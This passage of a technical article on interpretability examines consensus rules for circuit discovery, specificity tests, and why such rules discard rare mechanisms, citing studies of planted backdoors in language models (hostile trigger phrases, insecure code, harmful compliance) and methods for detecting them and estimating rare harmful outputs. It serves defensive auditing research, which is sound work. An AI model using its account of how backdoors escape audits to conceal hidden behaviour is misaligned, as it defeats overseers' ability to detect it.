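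The researcher still needs to retrain the SAE if the claim about the deployed model mentions a feature, because the SAE is then part of the evidence. A feature that disappears under another SAE seed might be an artefact, or it might be one direction in a plane that both SAEs span. The researcher can find out without training a second model by ablating the feature, then ablating the combination of features in the new SAE that best reproduces it, and comparing the effects on the model's output.

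## Components that recur without explaining the task

A component can recur across inputs, wordings and seeds because the model needs it for everything it does. An MLP block that turns word pieces into usable representations could appear in the circuits for addition, indirect objects and science questions without explaining any of those abilities in particular. Neither Mill's method of agreement nor a consensus rule can exclude such background conditions. Excluding them requires evidence of *specificity*, which is how much more a circuit matters for its own task than for other tasks.

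### Circuits that fit every task

Li and Subramani measured specificity on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard science questions of the ARC benchmark. In five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, they used 1,000 examples of each task to find circuits and another 200 to test them. They took the highest-scoring 10% of components as the circuit for each input, then combined these circuits into one circuit $S_P$ per task using a consensus rule with $P$ = 50%.

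They express recurrence as *reuse*, the average share of a per-input circuit $C_i$ that also belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

In the earlier toy case with heads A, B and C, the rule kept A and B at $P = 0.5$. Four of the five per-input circuits lie wholly inside that set, and the fifth, which consists of A and C, lies half inside, so reuse is 0.9.

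For specificity, they ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of percentage points that task A loses when they ablate task B's circuit. The *specificity gap* for A is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit reduces performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit. The table gives the results for EAP-IG and for relevance patching (RelP), another fast approximation to patching.

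| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks recurred very consistently but were hardly specific to their tasks. In the neuron circuits, few neurons recurred, but those that did mattered mainly for their own task, except on IOI, where ablating them changed nothing. The contrast held when Li and Subramani used mean ablation instead of zero ablation. Under EAP-IG, the gap was 1.6 points for the circuits of heads and MLP blocks and 36.1 points for the neuron circuits.

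Much of the reuse follows from how large the units are. EAP-IG gives MLP blocks high scores on almost any prompt. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and each of its per-input circuits is limited to 24 components. On addition, these circuits included an average of 23.7 MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, so high reuse was almost guaranteed. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit included all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. A language model can do very little without its MLP blocks, so a specificity gap near zero is also unsurprising.

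The random control has to match the circuit's mix of heads and MLP blocks, but for addition in Gemma 2 2B it can't. The circuit contains 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for the control. The control must have consisted mostly of heads, so the circuit could outperform it just because MLP blocks matter more than heads. This doesn't affect the specificity gap, which compares the tasks' circuits with one another.

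The choice of method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. The overlap between methods was still higher than the 0.05 or so expected by chance for circuits of this size. A researcher who used only EAP-IG could easily mistake its tendency to select MLP blocks for a property of the task.

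Li and Subramani also followed recurrence through the training of OLMo-2-1B, an open model whose developers released intermediate versions. Reuse at $P$ = 95% was highest in the first 32 billion of about four trillion training tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It was then below 27% on every task for most of the remaining training. The model's accuracy on addition, the colour questions and the science questions stayed near chance until the final phase. The components recurred most reliably when the model couldn't yet do these tasks, so their recurrence at that stage can't have reflected a method for doing them.

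Selecting components by recurrence can also identify the wrong part of a real mechanism. Li and Subramani found 256 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B that appeared in at least half of the per-input circuits for IOI. Ablating all 256 left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features instead reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because each prompt's top 10% contains more than 1,000 features. The conclusion is still plausible, since a feature for "Mary" would not be expected to recur on prompts without that name.

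### Background machinery or shared computation?

Low specificity isn't necessarily a fault. Li and Subramani suggest that models may learn general operations during training, such as retrieving an item from earlier in the text, and use them for many tasks. The shared components would then belong in the correct explanation of each task, and could help explain how models handle new situations.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported a likely case of shared computation in 2024. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for IOI and for naming the colour of an object shared 78% of their attention heads. The overlap alone is weak evidence, because Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between the circuits for addition and for science questions. But Merullo and colleagues also improved the model's performance on one task by editing four of the shared heads. This is better evidence, because there is no particular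 reason to expect a targeted edit to heads that do general background processing to improve one task.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three heads belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Head 4.10 sent 76% of its attention to the marker at the beginning of the text and 10% to the body of the prompt. Researchers call such a head an attention sink, and it is a good candidate for background machinery. Head 15.18 sent 74% of its attention to the body, including 34% to the digits in addition and 47% to the names in IOI, so it may perform a general retrieval step. Components that recur in all six tasks can therefore have quite different roles, although the attention figures come from 16 prompts per task and describe only where the heads attend.

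### Twelve neurons that pass the usual tests

Smaller groups of components can have the same problem. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models have one understandable job. In one demonstration, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", the name of the villain. Removing 18 neurons changes the answer to "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" is then 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers instead gives "Scar" a probability of 0.91.

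*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines what demonstrations like this establish, using smaller models and new groups of neurons. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons whose removal was expected to reduce the *margin*, which is the right option's logit minus the wrong option's.

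Zeroing the 12 neurons reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing the group, and the group behaved the same way on rephrased questions. Zeroing the group also reduced the margin by 24% on ten new questions. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all 20 questions, so even a consensus rule with $P = 1$ would have kept it.

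Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions instead of zeros. The margin changed by about 1% at most, even when the other question's right answer was the opposite letter. So there was no sign that the neurons carried either "Paris" or "A". Their activations were nearly constant, typically about 2.5 in size but differing from their average by only about 0.12.

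The other experiment used two-hop questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each on the 10 or 11 questions it could answer reliably. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In most cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer, here Simba, above the right one.

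| | Capital questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Intervening on the chosen neurons | Margin falls by 27% | Preferred answer changes in 28 of 32 cases |
| The same intervention on random neurons | No change | Changes in 0 of 32 cases |
| Fit of an additive model ($R^2$) | 0.99 | 0.84 to 0.90 |
| Correlation of subset effects with those on rephrased questions | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
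| Inserting values from an unrelated question of the same kind | Margin changes by about 1% | Margin falls by 85% to 92% |
| Using the same neurons on other questions | Margin falls by 24% | Margin falls by 9% to 18% |

The capital-city neurons look at least as convincing as the two-hop neurons by the usual tests. If the claim is that a group of neurons carries the content of a question, a consensus rule would even rank the wrong group higher. It would keep the neurons that do the same thing on every capital question and drop the ones that matter for *The Lion King*, because those do little for a question about the Eiffel Tower.

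However, the two-hop neurons' effect isn't entirely specific to the intermediate answer. Values from an unrelated two-hop question almost eliminated the margin, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer. The matching values reduced the margin on the neurons' own question further, by 152% to 189%, and typically raised the intermediate answer's logit by about 4.

Disruption could also explain some of the original demonstration. The three small models' typical mistake on two-hop questions was to give the intermediate answer, so the answer "Simba" might mean only that something had interfered with the second step. Yavuz didn't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and notes that Goodfire hasn't reported how it removed them. Testing those neurons with values from other riddles would help settle whether disruption played a part.

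#### How many of the neurons does it take?

Yavuz tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

Disjoint subsets existed mostly when the model was nearly undecided: in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, and the experiment covers only small models and interventions at the last token. But the pattern makes sense, because many small changes can flip a close decision. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.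 Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, and such neurons can be specific to a question and still fail to recur.

### Why random neurons are the wrong comparison

Replacing activations with their values from another question of the same form is a *content-matched control*. Like patching from a corrupted prompt, it tests only what differs between the two prompts. To see what difference this makes, write a neuron's activation on question $x$ as

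$$a(x) = \bar{a} + d(x),$$

where $\bar{a}$ is its average over questions of that kind and $d(x)$ is the part peculiar to $x$. Suppose the margin changes in proportion to the activation, with weight $w$. The two interventions then reduce the margin by

$$\text{zeroing: } w\bar{a} + w\,d(x), \qquad \text{swapping in question } x'\text{: } w\,d(x) - w\,d(x').$$

Zeroing removes the constant part along with the content, but the constant part cancels out in a swap. For the capital-city neurons, $d$ was about 5% of $\bar{a}$, so a swap should change the margin by about 5% of 27%, or roughly one percentage point in either direction. Yavuz measured a change close to this.

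A random-neuron control applies the same intervention to randomly chosen neurons and compares the effects. It shows that the selected neurons have unusually large effects, but Yavuz had selected them for that reason, and a large constant signal can also produce a large effect. Even a thousand random groups would not show whether the effect came from the constant $\bar{a}$ or the input-dependent $d(x)$.

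A content-matched control, which swaps values between prompts from the same task, tests whether a component carries the content of a question but not whether it is specific to the task. Every question here asked for a capital and required a letter as the answer, so the 12 neurons might still represent "answer with a letter", which this task needs and most text doesn't. A researcher could check this by inserting values from a different kind of prompt or by zeroing the neurons during unrelated tasks.

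### Moving a computation to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied content-matched controls to attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The study separates four kinds of evidence about a head:

- *Necessity:* removing the head damages the behaviour.
- *Decodability:* a simple classifier can read task information from the head's activation.
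- *Reversal:* restoring the head's own activation in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- *Transfer:* moving the activation into a different prompt makes the model perform the computation that the original prompt asked for.

Five attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looked like a promising explanation of how the model answers questions such as what time it will be in three hours. Removing them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on time questions and by at most 0.486 on any other kind of question. Most of the damage from removing head 0.0 arose while the model processed the prompt, and restoring the head's activation there reversed 82% of the damage.

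Quirke then copied the activation of head 0.0 from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction, and the answer to the addition question became about 3.4 times as probable. But the head was carrying something broad about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add, since the source prompt's answer became about 3.8 times as probable in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation.

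In the main comparison, eight heads or groups of heads worked mostly while the model read the prompt, and none of them passed the transfer test. In five cases, the likelihood of the source prompt's answer barely changed or fell, and in the other three, the controls had comparable effects. Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

These failures don't prove that no head carries a portable instruction, because the method might have missed one. A direction known to represent the task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. In a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention overrode the instruction in only one of three training runs. No positive control used attention heads in a full-sized model.

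Quirke also used a control in which the two prompts had the same answer but required different computations. A neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why this control is useful. It promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron recurs across these unrelated facts because they have the same answer. A swap between the two prompts would probably leave its contribution intact, while a swap with a question about Matthew might remove it. Together, those results would show that the neuron's contribution depends on the answer rather than the question.

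A content-matched control can also give a positive result when the components don't recur. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, found neuron circuits in the same Qwen model for seven tasks with an ordered cycle, such as weekdays, months and musical notes. The circuits overlapped little, with a median Jaccard index of 0.122. The researchers zeroed one task's neurons while the model worked on another task, then filled them with values from the first task. On a scale where 1 is complete restoration of the lost margin, values from a prompt with the same shift, such as two steps forward, restored 0.651 more than values from a prompt with a different shift.

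The activations therefore carried information about which shift to make. It is less clear that the matching values helped much. Their advantage averaged only 0.252 over three controls: different-shift values, values from the opposite side of the cycle, and random neurons. If both figures cover the same comparisons, the advantage over the last two controls averaged about 0.05. So the different-shift values may have done badly mainly because they pushed the model towards a wrong answer.

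### The paired test

A claim that a component has a specific role requires evidence that the component matters where the behaviour occurs and that it is absent or inert on comparable inputs where the behaviour doesn't occur. Recurrence is evidence only for the first condition. A feature counts as absent when it is inactive, but heads and MLP blocks always run, so the researcher has to check whether ablating or patching them makes a difference.

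The contrasting inputs should differ in what the claim mentions and in as little else as possible. The claim that Qwen's five heads matter especially for time arithmetic should be tested against other tasks, and it passes reasonably well. The claim that head 0.0 carries the instruction to add should be tested against a prompt with the same format that asks for subtraction, and it fails that test.

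A component can also matter on several tasks because they share a computation. Suppose a model uses a head that copies items from earlier in the text both to identify indirect objects and to name colours. The claim that it is an "indirect object head" fails the paired test because the head also matters for colours. The fix is to restate the claim as one about copying and to choose contrasts with nothing to copy. A real copying head should pass that test, but head 4.10 would probably fail any version of it if its role is the same on all text.

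Showing that a component is inert on the contrasting task takes as much care as showing that it is present, because backup heads can hide its effect. Inertness is also a matter of degree. Li and Subramani ablated the components that belonged to addition's circuit but not to another task's, and addition lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%. These components clearly matter more for addition, but they also affect other tasks.

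Researchers should also report the effect of ablation on each contrasting task separately, because an average can hide which tasks were damaged. The neuron circuits for easy and hard science questions had a Jaccard index of 0.35 to 0.56, while no other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19. If ablating the circuit for easy questions also damages performance on hard ones, the circuit probably contains neurons useful for science questions or multiple-choice questions in general. Similar damage to addition would suggest that it contains neurons used across unrelated tasks.

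## Rare but dangerous mechanisms that a consensus rule removes

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. Its components can easily pass the paired test, because they matter on inputs with the trigger and do nothing on similar inputs without it. They would still fail almost any consensus rule, since hardly any inputs contain the trigger. Such rules would also reject any other harmful mechanism that seldom acts.

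Sharkey and colleagues describe two aims of the field that conflict here. Researchers look for computation that a model uses across many inputs, because they think it explains how models generalise. They also hope to detect dangerous cognition and to predict behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

### The arithmetic of rarity

Suppose a mechanism is active on a share $p$ of inputs. When it is active, the analysis includes it in the per-input circuit with probability $d$. On all other inputs, the analysis wrongly includes it with probability $f$. Its expected recurrence is

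$$R = pd + (1-p)f.$$

With a perfect analysis ($d = 1$ and $f = 0$), the share of per-input circuits that contain a mechanism is $p$, the share of inputs on which it is active. A mechanism active on 1% of inputs appears in about 1% of the circuits, so any threshold well above 1% removes it, even if it completely determines the answer on those inputs.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help much if the analysis makes errors. Suppose $f$ is 2% and the mechanism acts on one input in 10,000. Its recurrence is then 2.01%, compared with 2.00% for a component that does nothing. The gap would reach two standard errors only after about eight million inputs.

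Averaging effects across inputs also lowers the scores of rare mechanisms. An effect of 5 on 1% of inputs averages 0.05, half the score of a component that adds 0.1 on every input. In the earlier toy case, averaging kept the strong but rare head C only because one input in five depended on it. Ranking components by their largest effect on any single input would keep rare mechanisms, but it would also favour components with noisy scores.

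All of this assumes that the sample contains at least one relevant input. The chance of that is $1-(1-p)^n$ for $n$ random inputs.

| How often the mechanism acts | Chance that 1,000 inputs include a case | Inputs needed for a 95% chance | Expected cases in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 | 100 |
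| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3 million | 1 |

If 1,000 random inputs include no case of a mechanism, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or about 3,000 events in a million uses.

### What 75 backdoored models did without the trigger

Backdoors make good test cases because the researchers who plant them know when the behaviour should appear. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small language models in various ways to produce 75 backdoored versions. Each version was supposed to repeat a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a trigger tag and answer normally when it contained a harmless tag.

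Every version produced the phrase on at least 94% of 1,000 new triggered prompts. On 1,000 prompts with the harmless tag, 59 of the 75 versions never produced it and none did so more than five times, for a total of 33 responses in 75,000 (0.04%). This maximum partly reflects the researchers' requirement that the rate on such prompts be at most 0.5%. A researcher looking for recurring components on the untriggered prompts would have seen no sign of the behaviour in most of these models.

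Masiak and colleagues used triggered prompts to find a circuit for every version. Each circuit could produce the phrase by itself, and ablating it stopped the phrase on all 1,000 test prompts. They allowed no exceptions, reasoning that a circuit that misses a rarely active mechanism could then never pass.

That is true only if the missed mechanism acts somewhere in the 1,000 prompts. One that acts on a single triggered prompt in 4,000 would be missed 78% of the time. When the researchers ablated the same circuits on 4,000 further triggered prompts, the phrase appeared between one and three times in 10 of the 75 models. They hadn't kept the generated text, so they can't tell whether these were backdoor responses or ordinary sentences containing the same words. One of the prompts was about hating chores, so an ordinary reply to it might have contained them. Even if all of them were backdoor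 responses, they would be consistent with a count of zero in the first 1,000 prompts.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A researcher who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed instead of what recurs across contexts. Kumar (2026) did this with a 360-million-parameter model in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*. The fine-tuned version wrote insecure database code when the prompt mentioned one year and was meant to write secure code when it mentioned another.

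Kumar compared two variants of the SAE. A *difference SAE* learns features of the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original model's. A *crosscoder* learns one shared set of features for both models' activations. The test set had 2,500 inputs, 500 of which contained the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 125 inputs (5%) where its value was highest.

All 125 inputs flagged by the best difference feature contained the trigger, so its precision was 1.0 and its recall was 0.25 (125 of the 500 triggered inputs). No feature could have done better with this cut-off. The best crosscoder features failed almost completely, except at one late layer, where precision reached 0.62. Kumar notes that newer types of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

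The numbers depend heavily on how common the trigger was. If only one input in 10,000 had contained it, the 5% cut-off would have made each feature active on 500 inputs for every triggered one, so precision could not have exceeded 0.2%. Kumar also needed to know which inputs were triggered to pick the best feature. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning leaves a trace that a single feature can isolate, but much weaker evidence that an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could find that feature.

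### Keeping only the features that backdoors share

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, applied a consensus rule to three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, another locked it behind a password, and the third made it give a fixed, menacing reply. For each backdoor, the researchers ran the original and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten SAE features whose activations changed most. They kept only the five features that appeared on at least two of the three lists.

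The paper argues that a feature unique to one backdoor may just reflect its task, trigger or dataset, whereas a recurring one is more likely to belong to a general mechanism. The overlap is very unlikely to be chance, since three random lists of ten from about 65,000 features would almost never share even one. However, the backdoored models were compared with the original model, not with one fine-tuned on harmless data, so the shared features could include some that shift under any fine-tuning.

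Changing the features' activations in other backdoors provides the better evidence. The table gives the best result from any of the five features, so it somewhat overstates their effect.

| Backdoor not used to choose the features | Largest reduction from suppressing a feature | Highest rate of the behaviour on clean prompts from amplifying a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 39% |
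| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a country | 81% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by editing weights directly | 42% | 30% |

The features matter beyond the backdoors they were found in. When Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the shared directions during fine-tuning, most of the backdoors they tried to train barely formed. The success rate of the country backdoor fell from 89% to 2% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 32% to 29% in a smaller Gemma model. Transfer was also weak for the backdoor that an attacker inserts by editing weights. Detectors based on SAE features scored 0.52 on it, where 0.5 is chance.

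They then tried a different kind of backdoor. The model had learned to associate a particular year with one country, and it carried that association over to unrelated questions. The five shared features neither responded strongly to this backdoor nor reliably suppressed it. The researchers went back to the features that had changed most in that one model and found two that did control the bias. Both responded narrowly to the country and its language.

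A rule that accepts only features found in two backdoors would normally discard both of these, since there is no reason to expect training a password lock to change a feature about one country. This is a single case in a single model, reported without detailed figures, but the rule's reasoning does fail here because the features specific to one backdoor were the mechanism.

### Rare in the data or unique to the model

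The shared-feature filter that Mahmoud and colleagues used removed mechanisms unique to one backdoor. They used triggered prompts from the start, so it didn't matter how rare the triggers would be in ordinary use. By contrast, a consensus rule that counts over ordinary inputs removes mechanisms that seldom act, even if every model has them.

| | Found in many models | Found in one model |
|---|---|---|
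| Acts on many inputs | Heads that copy words from earlier in the text | The unusual bracket matching in layer 0 of one small model |
| Acts on few inputs | A weakness that the same odd prompts expose in several models | A backdoor that an attacker planted in one model |

The rare untriggered responses in the study by Masiak and colleagues belong in the lower left. Of the 33, 20 came from five models that differed only in their training seed, and the same question, about how a sentence made the model feel, produced them in all five. More training runs would help confirm a weakness like that, but would provide no evidence about a backdoor that an attacker planted in one deployed model. The earlier doubt about a mechanism that nine other training runs lacked was reasonable only if all the models came from the same procedure, which isn't true when one has been tampered with.

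A behaviour can also be rare among a model's answers to the same prompt. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can produce thousands of safe answers and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

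A model judged the answers, and with so many samples even a tiny error rate matters. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer. The Olmo result suggests that the judge was more accurate than this, since an error rate above about one in 50,000 would have pushed Olmo's figure above 17.9%. Unless the judge made many more mistakes on Llama's answers, most of the increase for Llama must be real.

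A mechanism may also be rare because it is active in only a few of the outputs a model samples from the same prompt. The model's computation on the prompt is identical each time, and the runs diverge only after it samples different tokens. Repeating the circuit analysis on the prompt alone would therefore find the same circuit every time and could miss what happens in the rare continuation. The researcher has to analyse the prompt together with that continuation.

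### Are unstable features noise?

SAE features that don't recur when researchers retrain the SAE from another seed tend to be less active, so a filter for stability will also remove many rarely active features.

Most of what a consensus rule removes is probably unimportant, since the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 mostly tracked the surface of the text and mattered less to the model's predictions. But a backdoor's trigger may be a short string of letters, and a feature that detects it would look much like these unstable features. The trigger would hardly ever occur in the ordinary text used to get that result, so the feature could seem unimportant there and still control a dangerous behaviour.

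The SAE may also never learn the relevant feature, in which case the feature would be missing before any filter was applied. Kumar trained each SAE on 250,000 tokens. A trigger that occurred once in a million tokens would have only a 22% chance of appearing in a training set of that size.

A direct test would be to plant several backdoors, train SAEs on each model from many seeds, and check whether the features that control the backdoors are stable. The country-specific features are suggestive, but they were unique to one backdoor, which doesn't show that they are unstable across SAE seeds. Until someone runs that test, low stability is a reason to give a feature lower priority in a safety audit, but not a good one for dropping it.

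### A million features and a thousand false alarms

There is a serious case for filtering, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose a researcher tests a million features, ten of which are dangerous. If the test catches all ten but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of all alarms are real. At one working day per alarm, checking them all would take one researcher about four years.

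A million is a realistic number of features to test. The SAEs that Mahmoud and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B have about 131,000 features at each of seven layers, or more than 900,000 in total. A stricter test would produce fewer false alarms, but keeping the chance of even one at 5% would require an error rate of about five in 100 million. A test that strict would probably also miss some of the dangerous features. Without any requirement that findings recur, a search for rare mechanisms can therefore produce so many false alarms that the real mechanisms are hard to find.

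#### Recurrence within the triggering condition

The answer is to keep the requirement but change which inputs count. The first search can be permissive and keep any component with a large effect on even one input. For each candidate, the researcher then proposes a triggering condition, such as "the prompt mentions this year", and writes new inputs that meet it. If $T$ is the set of new inputs, the relevant recurrence is

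$$R_T(c) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i \in T} \mathbb{1}\{c \in C_i\}.$$

This is the same fraction as in the original consensus rule, but computed over $T$ instead of all inputs. A mechanism that acts on one ordinary input in 10,000 can have a recurrence close to 1 among inputs that meet its condition.

Suppose each of the 1,000 false alarms and ten real mechanisms is tested on 20 new inputs. As in the earlier calculation, a real mechanism passes each test with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3. Requiring at least 14 passes, a threshold of 0.7, keeps 99.8% of the real mechanisms and on average lets through about 0.3 of the 1,000 false alarms. Applying the same threshold to all inputs would have removed all ten real mechanisms.

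This works only if the tests fail independently. If a quarter of the false alarms came from a shared artefact of the tool, about 250 would pass, and the researcher would need a second tool to catch them.

The researcher must also state the condition without reference to the component. If $T$ means "the inputs on which this feature is active", the feature's recurrence is 1 by definition. Another person must be able to write new examples from the condition, and the component should be inert on matched inputs that don't meet it. If the trigger is one exact phrase, the researcher can keep the phrase and vary the rest of the prompt.

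Requiring the same components each time may also be too strict, even within the condition. Masiak and colleagues changed the order in which their search considered the small units that carry the fine-tuning. The resulting sets overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.07 to 0.23 and a shared core of three to nine units, yet every circuit built from them passed the tests. Counting only units found in every search would have discarded most of each working circuit. It would be fairer to count how often ablating the whole circuit stops the behaviour on new triggered inputs.

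### Finding and estimating rare behaviour

This procedure is limited because it needs at least one triggering input to start from. Masiak and colleagues acknowledge that their own method depends on knowing the trigger, which is often unrealistic. Other researchers try to find rare behaviour, or at least estimate how often it happens.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied transformers with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction on random inputs, for tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They calculated the true values from about four billion samples for each model and type of input, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. For an event with a probability of one in ten million, plain sampling with that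 many runs would give an estimate of zero more than 99% of the time.

One of their approaches was *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If $u(x)$ is an input's usual probability and $v(x)$ its altered one, the probability of an event $E$ is

$$\Pr(E) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim v}\left[\frac{u(x)}{v(x)}\,\mathbb{1}\{E \text{ occurs on } x\}\right].$$

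Suppose a phrase that always triggers the behaviour appears in one ordinary input in a million. A researcher draws 1,000 inputs from a distribution in which one in ten contains the phrase, and sees the behaviour about 100 times. Each occurrence is weighted by $10^{-6}/10^{-1} = 10^{-5}$, so the estimated rate on ordinary inputs is $100 \times 10^{-5}/1{,}000$, or one in a million. But if the altered distribution almost never produces a second trigger, the estimate will usually omit that trigger's contribution.

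The other approach was *activation extrapolation*. In one version, Wu and Hilton split each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombined the parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 samples into about four billion artificial ones. This doesn't require finding a triggering input, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

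Extrapolation might still be valuable where searching is hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but it is easy to estimate how often that code occurs. A backdoor with a well-hidden trigger could be just as hard to find by searching. Extrapolation might also miss it, because it treats the rare event as an extreme case of ordinary variation, and a planted mechanism may leave no sign in ordinary activations.

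Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, revisited the same task. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their alternative approaches the event through a series of levels, each fairly likely given the one before, so that a probability of one in a billion becomes, for instance, nine successive steps of one in ten. It beat the recombination method in two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, and nearly tied in the other. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because of its upward bias. The best estimator therefore depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm.

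#### Forecasting from a small test

Developers can also extrapolate from a small evaluation to a large deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even when every sampled answer is safe, because one query may produce the behaviour once in a thousand samples and another only once in a billion.

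They converted each probability $q$ to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log q)$. Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. The forecast fits that line to the ten highest scores and extends it:

$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that about one query in $n$ exceeds. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst query among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth.

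Jones and colleagues assume that the model will receive the same kinds of query in deployment as in testing. They also warn that, with only ten points, a forecast can depend on which queries happened to be in the test. A smooth tail is a plausible assumption for a gradual weakness, such as a refusal that fails slightly more often for some wordings. A backdoor may instead produce a jump, with a probability near zero on every tested query and near one when the trigger appears. The ten highest scores from untriggered queries could then fit a straight line perfectly and still provide no evidence about the backdoor.

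#### When the same prompt rarely goes wrong

Researchers can use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a rare kind of answer. Angell and colleagues added a direction to the model's activations that made harmful answers more likely, sampled from this altered model, and reweighted the answers by their probability under the original. This let them estimate harmful-answer rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

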